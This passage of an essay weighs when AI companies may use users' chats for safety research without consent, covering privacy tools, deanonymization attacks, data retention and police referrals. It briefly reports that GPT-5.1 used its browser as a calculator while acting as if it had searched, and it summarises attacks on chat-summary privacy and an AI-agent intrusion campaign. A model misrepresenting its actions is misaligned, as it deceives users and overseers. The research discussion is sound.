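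Researchers can also recruit people and observe them, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that play a companion or a fictional character. They couldn't record people's use of the commercial service Character.ai, so they built a similar platform. They interviewed 16 adults and followed another 102 for two weeks, all of whom gave written consent. The participants produced 17,305 exchanges and regularly reported their moods, which no company could learn reliably from chat logs alone. Among participants who were already depressed, lonely or anxious, the researchers saw short-term relief during use and, in some cases, worse depression after they stopped.

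But Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a current serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. This was a sensible protection, but it also left out the people for whom a companion chatbot might be most dangerous.

The best argument for using real conversations is that they show faults nobody thought to test for. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that handwritten tests can be narrow and unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as tests. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that evaluations based on de-identified ChatGPT conversations had revealed an unexpected form of deception in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

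OpenAI developed the method further in 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. Before releasing a model, the company uses recent conversations to predict how often the model will misbehave. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account identifiers and identifying details.

In another project, OpenAI had models search old conversations for places where the user's mood got worse and consider whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's published rules for model behavior. Researchers wouldn't get this clue from a role-played user who is always cooperative.

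Real conversations are hard to replace, but in both of these 2026 projects, OpenAI used chats only from people whose settings allowed it to use them for improving its models. Since it did the research without the people who had opted out, it is hard for any company to claim that such research is impracticable without them. The setting is on by default, so OpenAI still didn't have informed consent from the people it included. It remains unclear whether the research would still be practicable if the company had to ask each user and include only those who said yes.

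Conversations from consenting users would probably be enough to find common faults. If only 10% of users consented, OpenAI would still have millions of conversations to sample. A fault such as using a browser as a calculator is unlikely to depend much on whether the user is the type of person who agrees to research. Sheahan and Carroll are investigating whether outside researchers, who can't see company logs, could use WildChat for the same purpose. One difficulty is that the data is old. The conversations in the version that Suh and colleagues used for training run from April 2023 to May 2024, and people now ask chatbots to do things that models couldn't do then.

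A study of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users is a harder case. People may be least willing to share these conversations, just as the mental health patients were least willing to share their records, and researchers who recruit volunteers often exclude people at serious risk. Invented conversations might be too tidy to show how a model behaves when someone has been talking to it about their despair for three weeks. A company could make a good argument that it can't do this research properly with consent alone, but it should have to support that argument with a pilot in which it asks a random sample of users for consent and reports how many agree.

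### The Roblox study

A review board accepted that Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues could not practicably ask Roblox users for consent to study safety in their chats. The researchers recorded the public chat window in four popular games and used software to turn the video into text, collecting 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, many of them probably children. They replaced the usernames with codes and ran a language model on their own machines to pick out conversations that might be unsafe. They found grooming, bullying, threats and sexual messages that had got past Roblox's filter.

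None of the users had consented, and neither had the owners of the game servers. The researchers worked with their institutional review board on the protocol, and the full board reviewed it before approving it. They gave several reasons for not asking:

- People who know that someone is observing them may change how they behave, which would defeat the purpose of the study.
- In earlier research on chatrooms, moderators had banned the researchers who asked for consent, or so few people had agreed that the sample was unrepresentative.
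- Asking 105,214 people afterwards would be impractical, and could mean identifying people whose names the researchers had removed.

These are good reasons for a university team. The team could contact the players only by interrupting a game, and would ordinarily have needed a parent's permission for children too. The messages were also visible to any registered user on the same server, whereas the novelist thought hers were private.

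Most of these reasons don't apply to an AI company. Asking a user today can't change what she typed last month, and the companies already tell users in their terms that they monitor chats. A company like Anthropic runs its own product, so no moderator can ban it. It also knows which account each chat came from, at least until it separates the two, so it doesn't have to identify anyone to ask. Only the worry about an unrepresentative sample still applies, and how much it matters depends on what the company wants to learn.

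Roblox would have had a weaker case for a waiver than the university team did, even with the same messages, because it could have asked its players or their parents for consent. But Roblox had less reason to publish a study of how badly its filter worked. If boards had required everyone's consent, the public might not have learned about these failures unless the company disclosed them.

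## Whether the work needs identifiable conversations

The Roblox researchers replaced usernames with codes because they only wanted to know what players wrote. A review board expects the same restraint from anyone who asks for a waiver, so before it could make its third finding, a chatbot company would have to show that its safety team can't practicably do the work with conversations that nobody could trace to the users who wrote them.

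### What counts as identifiable

Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the investigator can "readily" find out whose it is, but the regulation doesn't specify how much search time or which tools "readily" allows. Because the test depends on what the particular investigator can find out, the same chat could be identifiable to an Anthropic engineer who can look up the account but not to a visiting scholar who gets only the text.

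Federal guidance on coded data follows the same reasoning. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with numbers and keeps the list that connects them. A researcher who receives the numbered records is not using identifiable information if an agreement or written policy forbids the hospital from ever giving her the list and the records don't otherwise reveal who the patients are. Anthropic could try something similar with flagged chats, but since it can reconnect them to the users who wrote them, a board would want proof that the people who train classifiers can never make that connection.

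The 2017 revision of the Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years and to consider whether new technologies make more information identifiable. Language models that can search the web are an obvious technology to consider.

### Why removing names is not enough

Identifying details can appear anywhere in a chat, and many of them don't look like identifiers. This makes them harder for software to remove than a patient's name in the name field of a hospital record.

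Suppose the novelist never types her name but mentions that she publishes crime novels, lives in a certain county and has a brother in treatment for addiction. To use invented figures, if 1 in 10,000 of a country's 50 million adults is a published crime novelist, there are 5,000 of them. If 2% of those live in her county, 100 remain, and if 1 in 100 of those has a brother in treatment, the expected number of people who fit all three details is one.

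In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data*, it looks for eight categories of personal data: people's names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, dates, web links, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these categories covers the novelist's profession or her brother's addiction.

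The filter also makes mistakes within its categories. OpenAI reports an F1 score above 97% on corrected test sets. F1 combines recall, the share of personal data the filter catches, with precision, the share of what it flags that is personal data. Suppose its recall is 97%, and a company runs it on 20 million conversations, the number OpenAI had to give the newspapers. If 35% contain personal data, as in the sample studied by Karnam and colleagues, that is 7 million conversations. Even if each contained only one personal detail, the filter would miss about 210,000 details. A conversation with ten such details would have a 26% chance of still containing at least one after filtering, assuming the misses are independent.

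Language models have also made it much easier to identify people from whatever text the filter leaves in. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li examined 24 interviews with scientists from a collection that Anthropic had published without names. Using widely available language models with web search, Li linked six to particular scientific works, and in some cases to a single person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues matched people's pseudonymous writing in one collection to their writing in another. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches.

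These attacks work only if the person has left other traces to compare with the chat. Many chatbot users have published little, but a novelist might have a website and a few newspaper interviews. In 2017, a board could reasonably have said that identifying her from a redacted chat would require a detective's skills. It should now assume that an investigator with an ordinary chatbot subscription might be able to do it, and so treat most redacted full-length chats as identifiable.

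A company could delete every profession, illness, place and family relationship as well. The remaining text would be much safer, but useless for studying how a chatbot advises a sick teacher. Companies can reduce this trade-off by giving researchers a description of many conversations instead of the text of each one.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to let its staff study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

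1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts attributes such as its language, its topic and what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each short description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary for the whole group.
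4. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or too few conversations.
5. Claude audits the remaining summaries and removes any that might point to a particular person.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so staff could start with creative writing and work down to crime plots. The novelist's chapter might be part of a group titled "Help with murder scenes for fiction", without her brother or her county appearing anywhere. Without the minimum number of users, one person who discussed her divorce in 500 conversations could form a group by herself.

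To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers had a language model write nearly 20,000 conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can count common topics, although invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones. In privacy tests, private information became rarer at each step and had almost disappeared from the final summaries. The researchers relied partly on Claude to judge this, so both Clio's audit and their test of it could have missed details that Claude didn't recognise as identifying.

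Anthropic has used Clio for safety work as well as for its published studies of AI use. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The abuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts, because no single conversation looked like a violation. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the decisions of its safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged some harmless content, including job seekers' CVs and fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A similar comparison could show that the classifiers wrongly flag novelists who ask about poisons, without anyone at the company reading the novelists' chats.

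To remove the spam network, however, Anthropic had to know which accounts were in it. Summaries alone would have shown only that the network existed.

### An attack on the summaries

Clio's protections are sensible, but none comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested whether an attacker could learn about someone else from Clio's output by adding conversations to the data. They used invented medical chats, not Anthropic's records. An attacker who knew a target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The rate approached 100% when they ran Clio with certain other language models and gave the attacker more information about the target. Clio's automated privacy audit missed major leaks.

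The attacker needs access to Clio's summaries, most of which never leave Anthropic, so the risk to an ordinary user is much lower than 39%. But the result undermines the idea that several imperfect protections add up to a reliable one, and it matters most when a company publishes its summaries.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they already know. Let D be a collection of data, and let D′ be the same collection without one person's data. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

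Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε is more private. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which simple methods can set to zero.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users mentioned a sibling's addiction last month. The true number is 412 with the novelist and 411 without her. The company chooses ε = 0.69, which makes e^ε about 2, and adds random noise with an average size of about 1.4. Any published figure is then at most twice as likely with her in the data as without her. If a neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that she was among the 412, seeing the figure could raise that estimate to 67% at most.

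Differential privacy works well for common behaviour and badly for rare behaviour, because an error of one or two hardly matters in a count of 412 but could make a count of three useless.

The protection also weakens each time the company publishes another result that uses the same person's data. If the novelist mentions her brother every month, and the company publishes ten monthly counts with the same ε, the factor of 2 could grow to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a company advertises differential privacy without giving its total ε, users can't tell how much protection they have.

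*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) applies the method to chat summaries. It groups conversations as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts their members. It then extracts a few keywords from each conversation and counts the keywords in each group, again with noise. A language model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Since the keywords are already private in the mathematical sense, nothing the model does with them can weaken the guarantee.

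This method loses detail. A model given only the keywords "poison", "chapter" and "detective" can infer that people are writing crime fiction, but not that they are annoyed because the chatbot keeps refusing. Small groups and unusual keywords tend to disappear in the noise. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a pipeline modelled on Clio and found that Urania still produced useful summaries, while making it harder to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. That trade-off suits a study of flattery, but a team looking for five people who are planning an attack would learn nothing, because the method is designed to hide them.

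### The 30-day rule

Until June 2026, some businesses used all of Anthropic's models under zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which Anthropic does not keep prompts and replies after processing a request. Under ZDR, Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers and made exceptions for legal duties and misuse.

On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, or spread an espionage campaign over many harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic said that detecting such threats "requires temporarily retaining prompts and outputs".

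By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored text. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service also had to accept retention, but their data stayed with the cloud provider.

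Anthropic expected businesses to dislike its retention rule. It wrote in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

The following week, on August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some risks appear only across several interactions. One of its executives gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. But OpenAI said automated systems could find such patterns without its staff having access to the text.

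On September 1, twelve weeks after its own rule took effect, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how EFS lets businesses store the monitored text in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large banks that found it difficult to use models with data retention. It can't have built EFS in the thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, but the competition may have affected the timing of the announcement.

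### Who can see what

With Private Safety Processing, either the customer stores the text, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's technical guide, explains the first option. When a classifier refers an exchange for monitoring, or the system samples it, the software encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage. The customer must keep it there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is stored, but no copy of it.

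If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. As the law requires, OpenAI makes one exception for images that may show child sexual abuse and keeps them for manual review.

EFS also sends its alerts to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes each alert as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can then look up the original text in its own storage. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the text, and neither company may use it to train models or classifiers. Customers can switch on each part of EFS separately, and the table assumes all of them are on.

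| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI, customer storage | OpenAI, own storage | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Customer's cloud account |
| Who analyses it first | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers | Customer | Customer | Customer |
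| What limits the AI company's staff | Access rules and a log | They hold no copy | They hold no key | They hold no copy or key |

The AI companies can no longer check a flag themselves. If OpenAI's system reports a severe cyberattack and the customer says it was a training exercise, OpenAI has to decide whether to act without seeing the conversation, unless the customer shares it. Customers also take on more work. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts itself and pay for the storage.

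Sending the evidence to the customer works well if an employee misuses the model or a thief steals the customer's password, but if the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the people planning the attack. The companies limit this risk by offering these arrangements only to customers they consider eligible.

The new systems don't protect employees from their employers either. If the novelist asks her poisoning question on her publisher's account, a colleague in the security department may read it instead of a stranger at Anthropic, which she might well find worse.

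### What the episode shows about necessity

Part of Anthropic's argument for the 30-day rule was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. OpenAI agreed. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, reported by Anthropic in September, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. To find such a pattern, a system seems to need some record of earlier requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), makes this point about OpenAI's design.

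This doesn't mean the AI company must hold the record or that its staff must be able to read it. Both companies now offer products built on the assumption that neither is necessary. With EFS, customers still have to store text that Anthropic's systems can monitor, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. A temporary record is therefore still needed, but the company no longer needs access to it.

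Anthropic's temporary arrangements are further evidence. While it finished EFS, it let eligible customers use its *Covered Models* (those under the 30-day rule) with zero data retention for their own internal applications. This applied to the Fable models but not to Mythos. Anthropic's classifiers still checked requests in real time, but it had no stored text to search for longer patterns. It evidently thought the risk from these customers was acceptable for a few months, and it reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Because it chose the customers, this doesn't show that it could safely do the same for everybody.

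The episode also doesn't show that the new systems catch as many attacks. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Gogia thinks that the architecture is feasible and that verification is the hard part. The companies could produce better evidence by staging a few hundred attacks, then comparing how many each design detects and how many innocent customers it flags.

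OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective. OpenAI's developer documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper and describes a fallback called Safety Retention. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero data retention. Its staff may then read the text that its classifiers flag. OpenAI therefore still expects to sometimes need to read conversations, but it treats this as an exception it must justify for a particular customer.

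EFS reached public beta only in November, when Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. In the talk summary *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems. Software that reveals only an alert category today could reveal more after an update, unless customers can check what is running.

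A review board could fairly be sceptical of a company's first claim that a practice is necessary. Anthropic had called retention essential, but found a less intrusive design after banks objected. Under SACHRP's reading of "practicably", the cost and trouble of building that design would not alone have justified doing without it.

### Why consumers did not get the same protection

OpenAI's new system is for eligible business and developer customers, and Axios reports that it doesn't cover people on ChatGPT's free or paid consumer plans. The current version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that consumer plans are "unaffected", because Anthropic already stores those conversations. Consumers were thus already subject to roughly the same rule that banks found unacceptable, and flagged consumer chats can be kept for much longer than 30 days.

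There are good reasons for some of the difference between business and consumer accounts. A bank has a security team that can investigate an alert about an employee. A consumer has no such team, and if she is planning a poisoning, sending her the evidence would only warn her. Anyone can open a consumer account in a few minutes, whereas the AI companies select the businesses that get zero data retention. Most consumers also want to see their old chats and have no cloud storage of their own.

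But these reasons count mainly against letting consumers hold the evidence. They don't rule out having OpenAI encrypt stored consumer chats, search them with automated systems, and show its staff only a category and a severity. Staff then couldn't check flags before closing an account, which could be bad for innocent users. The novelist might want a person to read her chapter if the alternative were an automatic ban. A company could address this concern by asking her permission to open the chat when she appeals, much as OpenAI lets business customers choose what to share.

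Bargaining power is a simpler explanation for the difference. A large bank can refuse to buy a product, and its regulators may forbid it from sharing certain records, while the novelist can only close her account. The companies would also lose training data if they couldn't read consumers' chats.

### Findings for the three uses

Alignment research usually doesn't need identifiable conversations. A team that wants to know how often a chatbot flatters people can use totals or summaries, preferably with differential privacy if it plans to publish them. A board should refuse a waiver to a team that insists on full chats with account details for this purpose. OpenAI had a better reason to keep chats linked to users in its traffic study, which followed the same people for three months. But it could have replaced the internal user identifiers with random study codes after matching the survey answers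 to users. Rare crises are harder to study this way because minimum group sizes and added noise could hide the conversations that matter. Researchers studying them may need the text of the conversations, but not the users' identities.

Training a classifier requires realistic text, but the text doesn't have to be linked to a user's account. The classifier has to learn that the novelist's poisoning scene is fiction, and it can learn this just as well if her brother becomes a cousin and her county is removed. A company could have software make these changes before anyone labels the chat, then test whether the resulting classifier performs worse on real conversations from volunteers. Unless the classifier performs worse, a board shouldn't accept that training needs identifiable chats. The ban on training with EFS data doesn't resolve this question, because Anthropic can still train its classifiers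 on flagged consumer chats.

Misuse detection needs a link to an account, since a company can't stop a poisoner if it knows only that 1 in 10,000 users is one. A board could make the third finding for that link, even though the work fails the minimal-risk test. But the company can close an account using only its number, and it needs the user's name only if it reports the user to the police. Its staff don't need to read conversations that no system has flagged.

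## Users' rights and welfare, and what they are told afterwards

The last two of the board's five findings concern people's rights and welfare, and what researchers tell them afterwards. Misuse detection requires linking conversations to accounts, which also lets a company ban a user or report her to the police.

For the fourth finding, the board must decide whether waiving consent would itself leave people worse off, even if the study poses only minimal risk. They might lose the benefit of a promise, such as a clinic's assurance that it would never share their records. They might also lose a chance to protect themselves.

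When Anthropic uses the novelist's flagged chat without asking, she loses at least the chance to protect herself. If Anthropic had asked first, she could have taken out her brother's addiction or explained that the poisoning was fiction. A patient whose discharge date is only counted in a table of totals has no such loss. The novelist, too, has much less to protect herself from if software counts flattering replies and keeps only the totals. A board could therefore make the fourth finding, that waiving consent won't adversely affect users' rights and welfare, for a good deal of alignment research.

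### Users who have already said no

Broad consent is general permission for future research, which a hospital might seek from its patients. The request must be specific enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. If the institution doesn't plan to tell people about each study, it must warn them of this and tell them that they might have refused some of the studies.

Under the current eCFR text of the Common Rule, if a person refuses consent, a review board "cannot waive consent" for keeping that person's identifiable information or reusing it in research. Iowa State University's *Understanding Broad Consent* (2023) explains this rule under the heading "Subjects' Refusal Means No".

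Anthropic's safety exception does the opposite. Once the company flags a chat, it may train on it even if the user has said no.

But the bar has limits that help the company. SACHRP's *Recommendations for Broad Consent Guidance* (2017) advised the health department to count only an unambiguous written or spoken no as a refusal. By that standard, users who leave a training setting on have neither agreed nor refused. The novelist did more than stay silent, because she switched off a setting that was on by default.

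SACHRP also said that when someone refuses, an institution may destroy their records, remove the identifiers and use the rest in research, or keep the records identifiable for purposes other than research, such as quality improvement. Anthropic could use this to defend itself well, since searching for poisoners isn't research and the company separates flagged chats from user IDs before training on them. But it can reconnect the chats to the IDs later, and a full-length chat may identify its author even without an ID. The bar on using identifiable records in research would therefore still apply to a study of her full chat.

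Anthropic could also reply that she never refused safety work. She turned off a setting about improving its models, and many people who don't want to help build a commercial product would gladly help catch poisoners. This is a reasonable defence of training a classifier that only scores messages. It doesn't work for training generative models on flagged chats, which Anthropic's terms also allow, because those are the models she would most naturally think she had opted out of training.

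To find out what users mean when they opt out, the company could ask a random sample of them or add a separate switch for safety research. If 90% of those who opted out had no objection to classifier training, the company's reply would be much stronger, but it would still have to leave out the other 10%.

A rule that binds only institutions that ask for consent gives them a reason not to ask. SACHRP worried that researchers would skip asking and seek a waiver if too many answers counted as refusals. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* says its board doesn't plan to offer broad consent, because investigators would need a sophisticated system to track people's answers and can use other routes. Similarly, an AI company that gave users no setting to control whether their conversations are used for training would have no refusals to respect. If regulators copied the rule without also requiring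 companies to ask, users could end up with fewer choices than they have now.

### Keeping research records from the police

American researchers who study subjects such as drug use often hold a certificate of confidentiality. Under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act, a researcher with a certificate generally may not give courts or the police identifiable, sensitive information about participants without the participants' consent. The National Institutes of Health issues certificates automatically for the research it funds, and other health researchers can apply for one. People are more likely to describe their drug use honestly if their answers can't be used to convict them.

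To detect misuse, the company searches chats so that it can act against particular users. OpenAI (2026) lists research and preventing misuse as separate purposes, but it may use the same personal data for both. A research team that labels accounts for signs of loneliness could therefore be creating a list that a safety team would find useful. Before waiving consent, a board should require a written rule that research labels never reach the people who ban users.

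Researchers sometimes break confidentiality. Some laws require them to report child abuse, and teams that interview suicidal people normally have a plan for participants in immediate danger. Participants can read about these limits in the consent form before they say anything, but if the review board waives consent, they may never see a form.

A board couldn't make the fourth finding, on users' rights and welfare, for misuse detection as a whole. Although a poisoner has no right to keep his account, the company could also close the accounts of people it flagged by mistake, who did nothing wrong.

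### Bans, appeals and referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. This goes further than OpenAI's moderation page, which says only that staff "may" review them. If staff find an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban her other accounts and try to stop her from opening new ones, though she can appeal.

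OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. But TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for people's privacy.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't said how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the announcement didn't give the number of banned accounts either.

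Child abuse reports are far more common. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Several reports can concern the same person. OpenAI explains in an earlier publication that the reports can include information about the user, and that the centre passes them to the police.

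Governments also ask OpenAI for user data. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier content requests, but only one of the ten earlier emergency requests.

Anthropic has told the public less about when it goes to the police. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the users, even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic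 Can*, complains that the company has not published a threshold for reporting users to the police.

Companies have a good reason to report threats even when they doubt them, because their staff can't visit a suspect or check whether he owns a gun. But these threats were against Anthropic, so the possible victim was also deciding whether to break a user's confidentiality. An outside reviewer would be particularly useful in such cases.

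### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and took her own life.

OpenAI had first flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company banned her account but decided that the case did not meet its standard for telling the police, according to oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, which relies on CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the case.

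British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on September 21. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes the province's claim that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province attributes this to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Survivors and victims' families have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims before the province sued.

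OpenAI argued on December 7 that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It said it does not have the duty that the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976 places on psychotherapists in California, who must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

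Either side could use those numbers. They suggest that the chatbot often did what its developers intended, but also that OpenAI had a long record of a user repeatedly asking for things it thought she shouldn't have. The same filing discusses her reaction to updates from autumn 2025, so she was still using ChatGPT months after the first flag.

OpenAI also tried to keep her chats sealed. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. A federal judge allowed only narrow redactions.

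Since the shooting, OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. The company also promised a public safety report every six months. But its April policy kept "imminent and credible" as the test for calling the police.

The critics' case for a lower threshold is strong here, because OpenAI knew about the account eight months before the attack and its staff reportedly wanted to act. But the public knows about this account because its owner went on to kill. To judge a threshold, we'd also need to know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 users a year write such things and five of them later attack someone. Reporting them all would give the police 1,000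 names for every attacker. That might still be worth doing if officers only made a quiet check, but not if they arrested people.

The research criteria are little help with this choice. The fourth finding protects the subjects of a study, who here would be the users. The decision by ChatGPT's owner mattered to the children at the school whether or not they used ChatGPT, so a board that considered only subjects could leave them out.

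### Reports that help and reports that harm

A 2026 Florida case shows that referring a user's chats to law enforcement can lead to a prosecution. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with a gun. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. Local detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). They didn't have to rely on the chats alone, because he had contacted her repeatedly after she tried to block him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer said he owned no guns.

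A Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success is less clear. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and, as Rijo recounts, says OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

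That second complaint matters even if the farmer is guilty. If a chatbot invites a user to continue a story, his next message could look like a confession to someone who sees only his messages. A company that reports a user should therefore send enough of the conversation, including the chatbot's replies, for the police to understand what he wrote.

One well-documented wrongful report came from photo scanning rather than a chatbot. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, so he lost years of emails and family photographs.

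This mistake remained uncorrected after human review, an appeal and a police investigation that cleared him. The novelist would face the same danger if Anthropic's reviewers saw her poisoning scene without the chapters around it. An appeal would protect her only if someone new read the context and could reverse the decision.

### Whether monitoring deters people from seeking help

The article on the Florida case argues that if users know staff may read their chats and call the police, people who need help could start censoring themselves, leaving dangerous intentions hidden. The argument is plausible, but the article has no data to support it.

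Evidence from other settings supports this. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. The readers were mostly looking up lawful information. But the finding may not apply to chatbots, because reading about terrorism is very different from disclosing suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot can offer a lonely person conversation in the middle of the night, which Wikipedia can't.

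A closer comparison is the state laws that followed *Tarasoff*. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that patients stop disclosing violent thoughts, so therapists lose the chance to talk them out of acting. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways he couldn't measure. Still, his result gives some reason to doubt that more reporting always makes potential victims safer.

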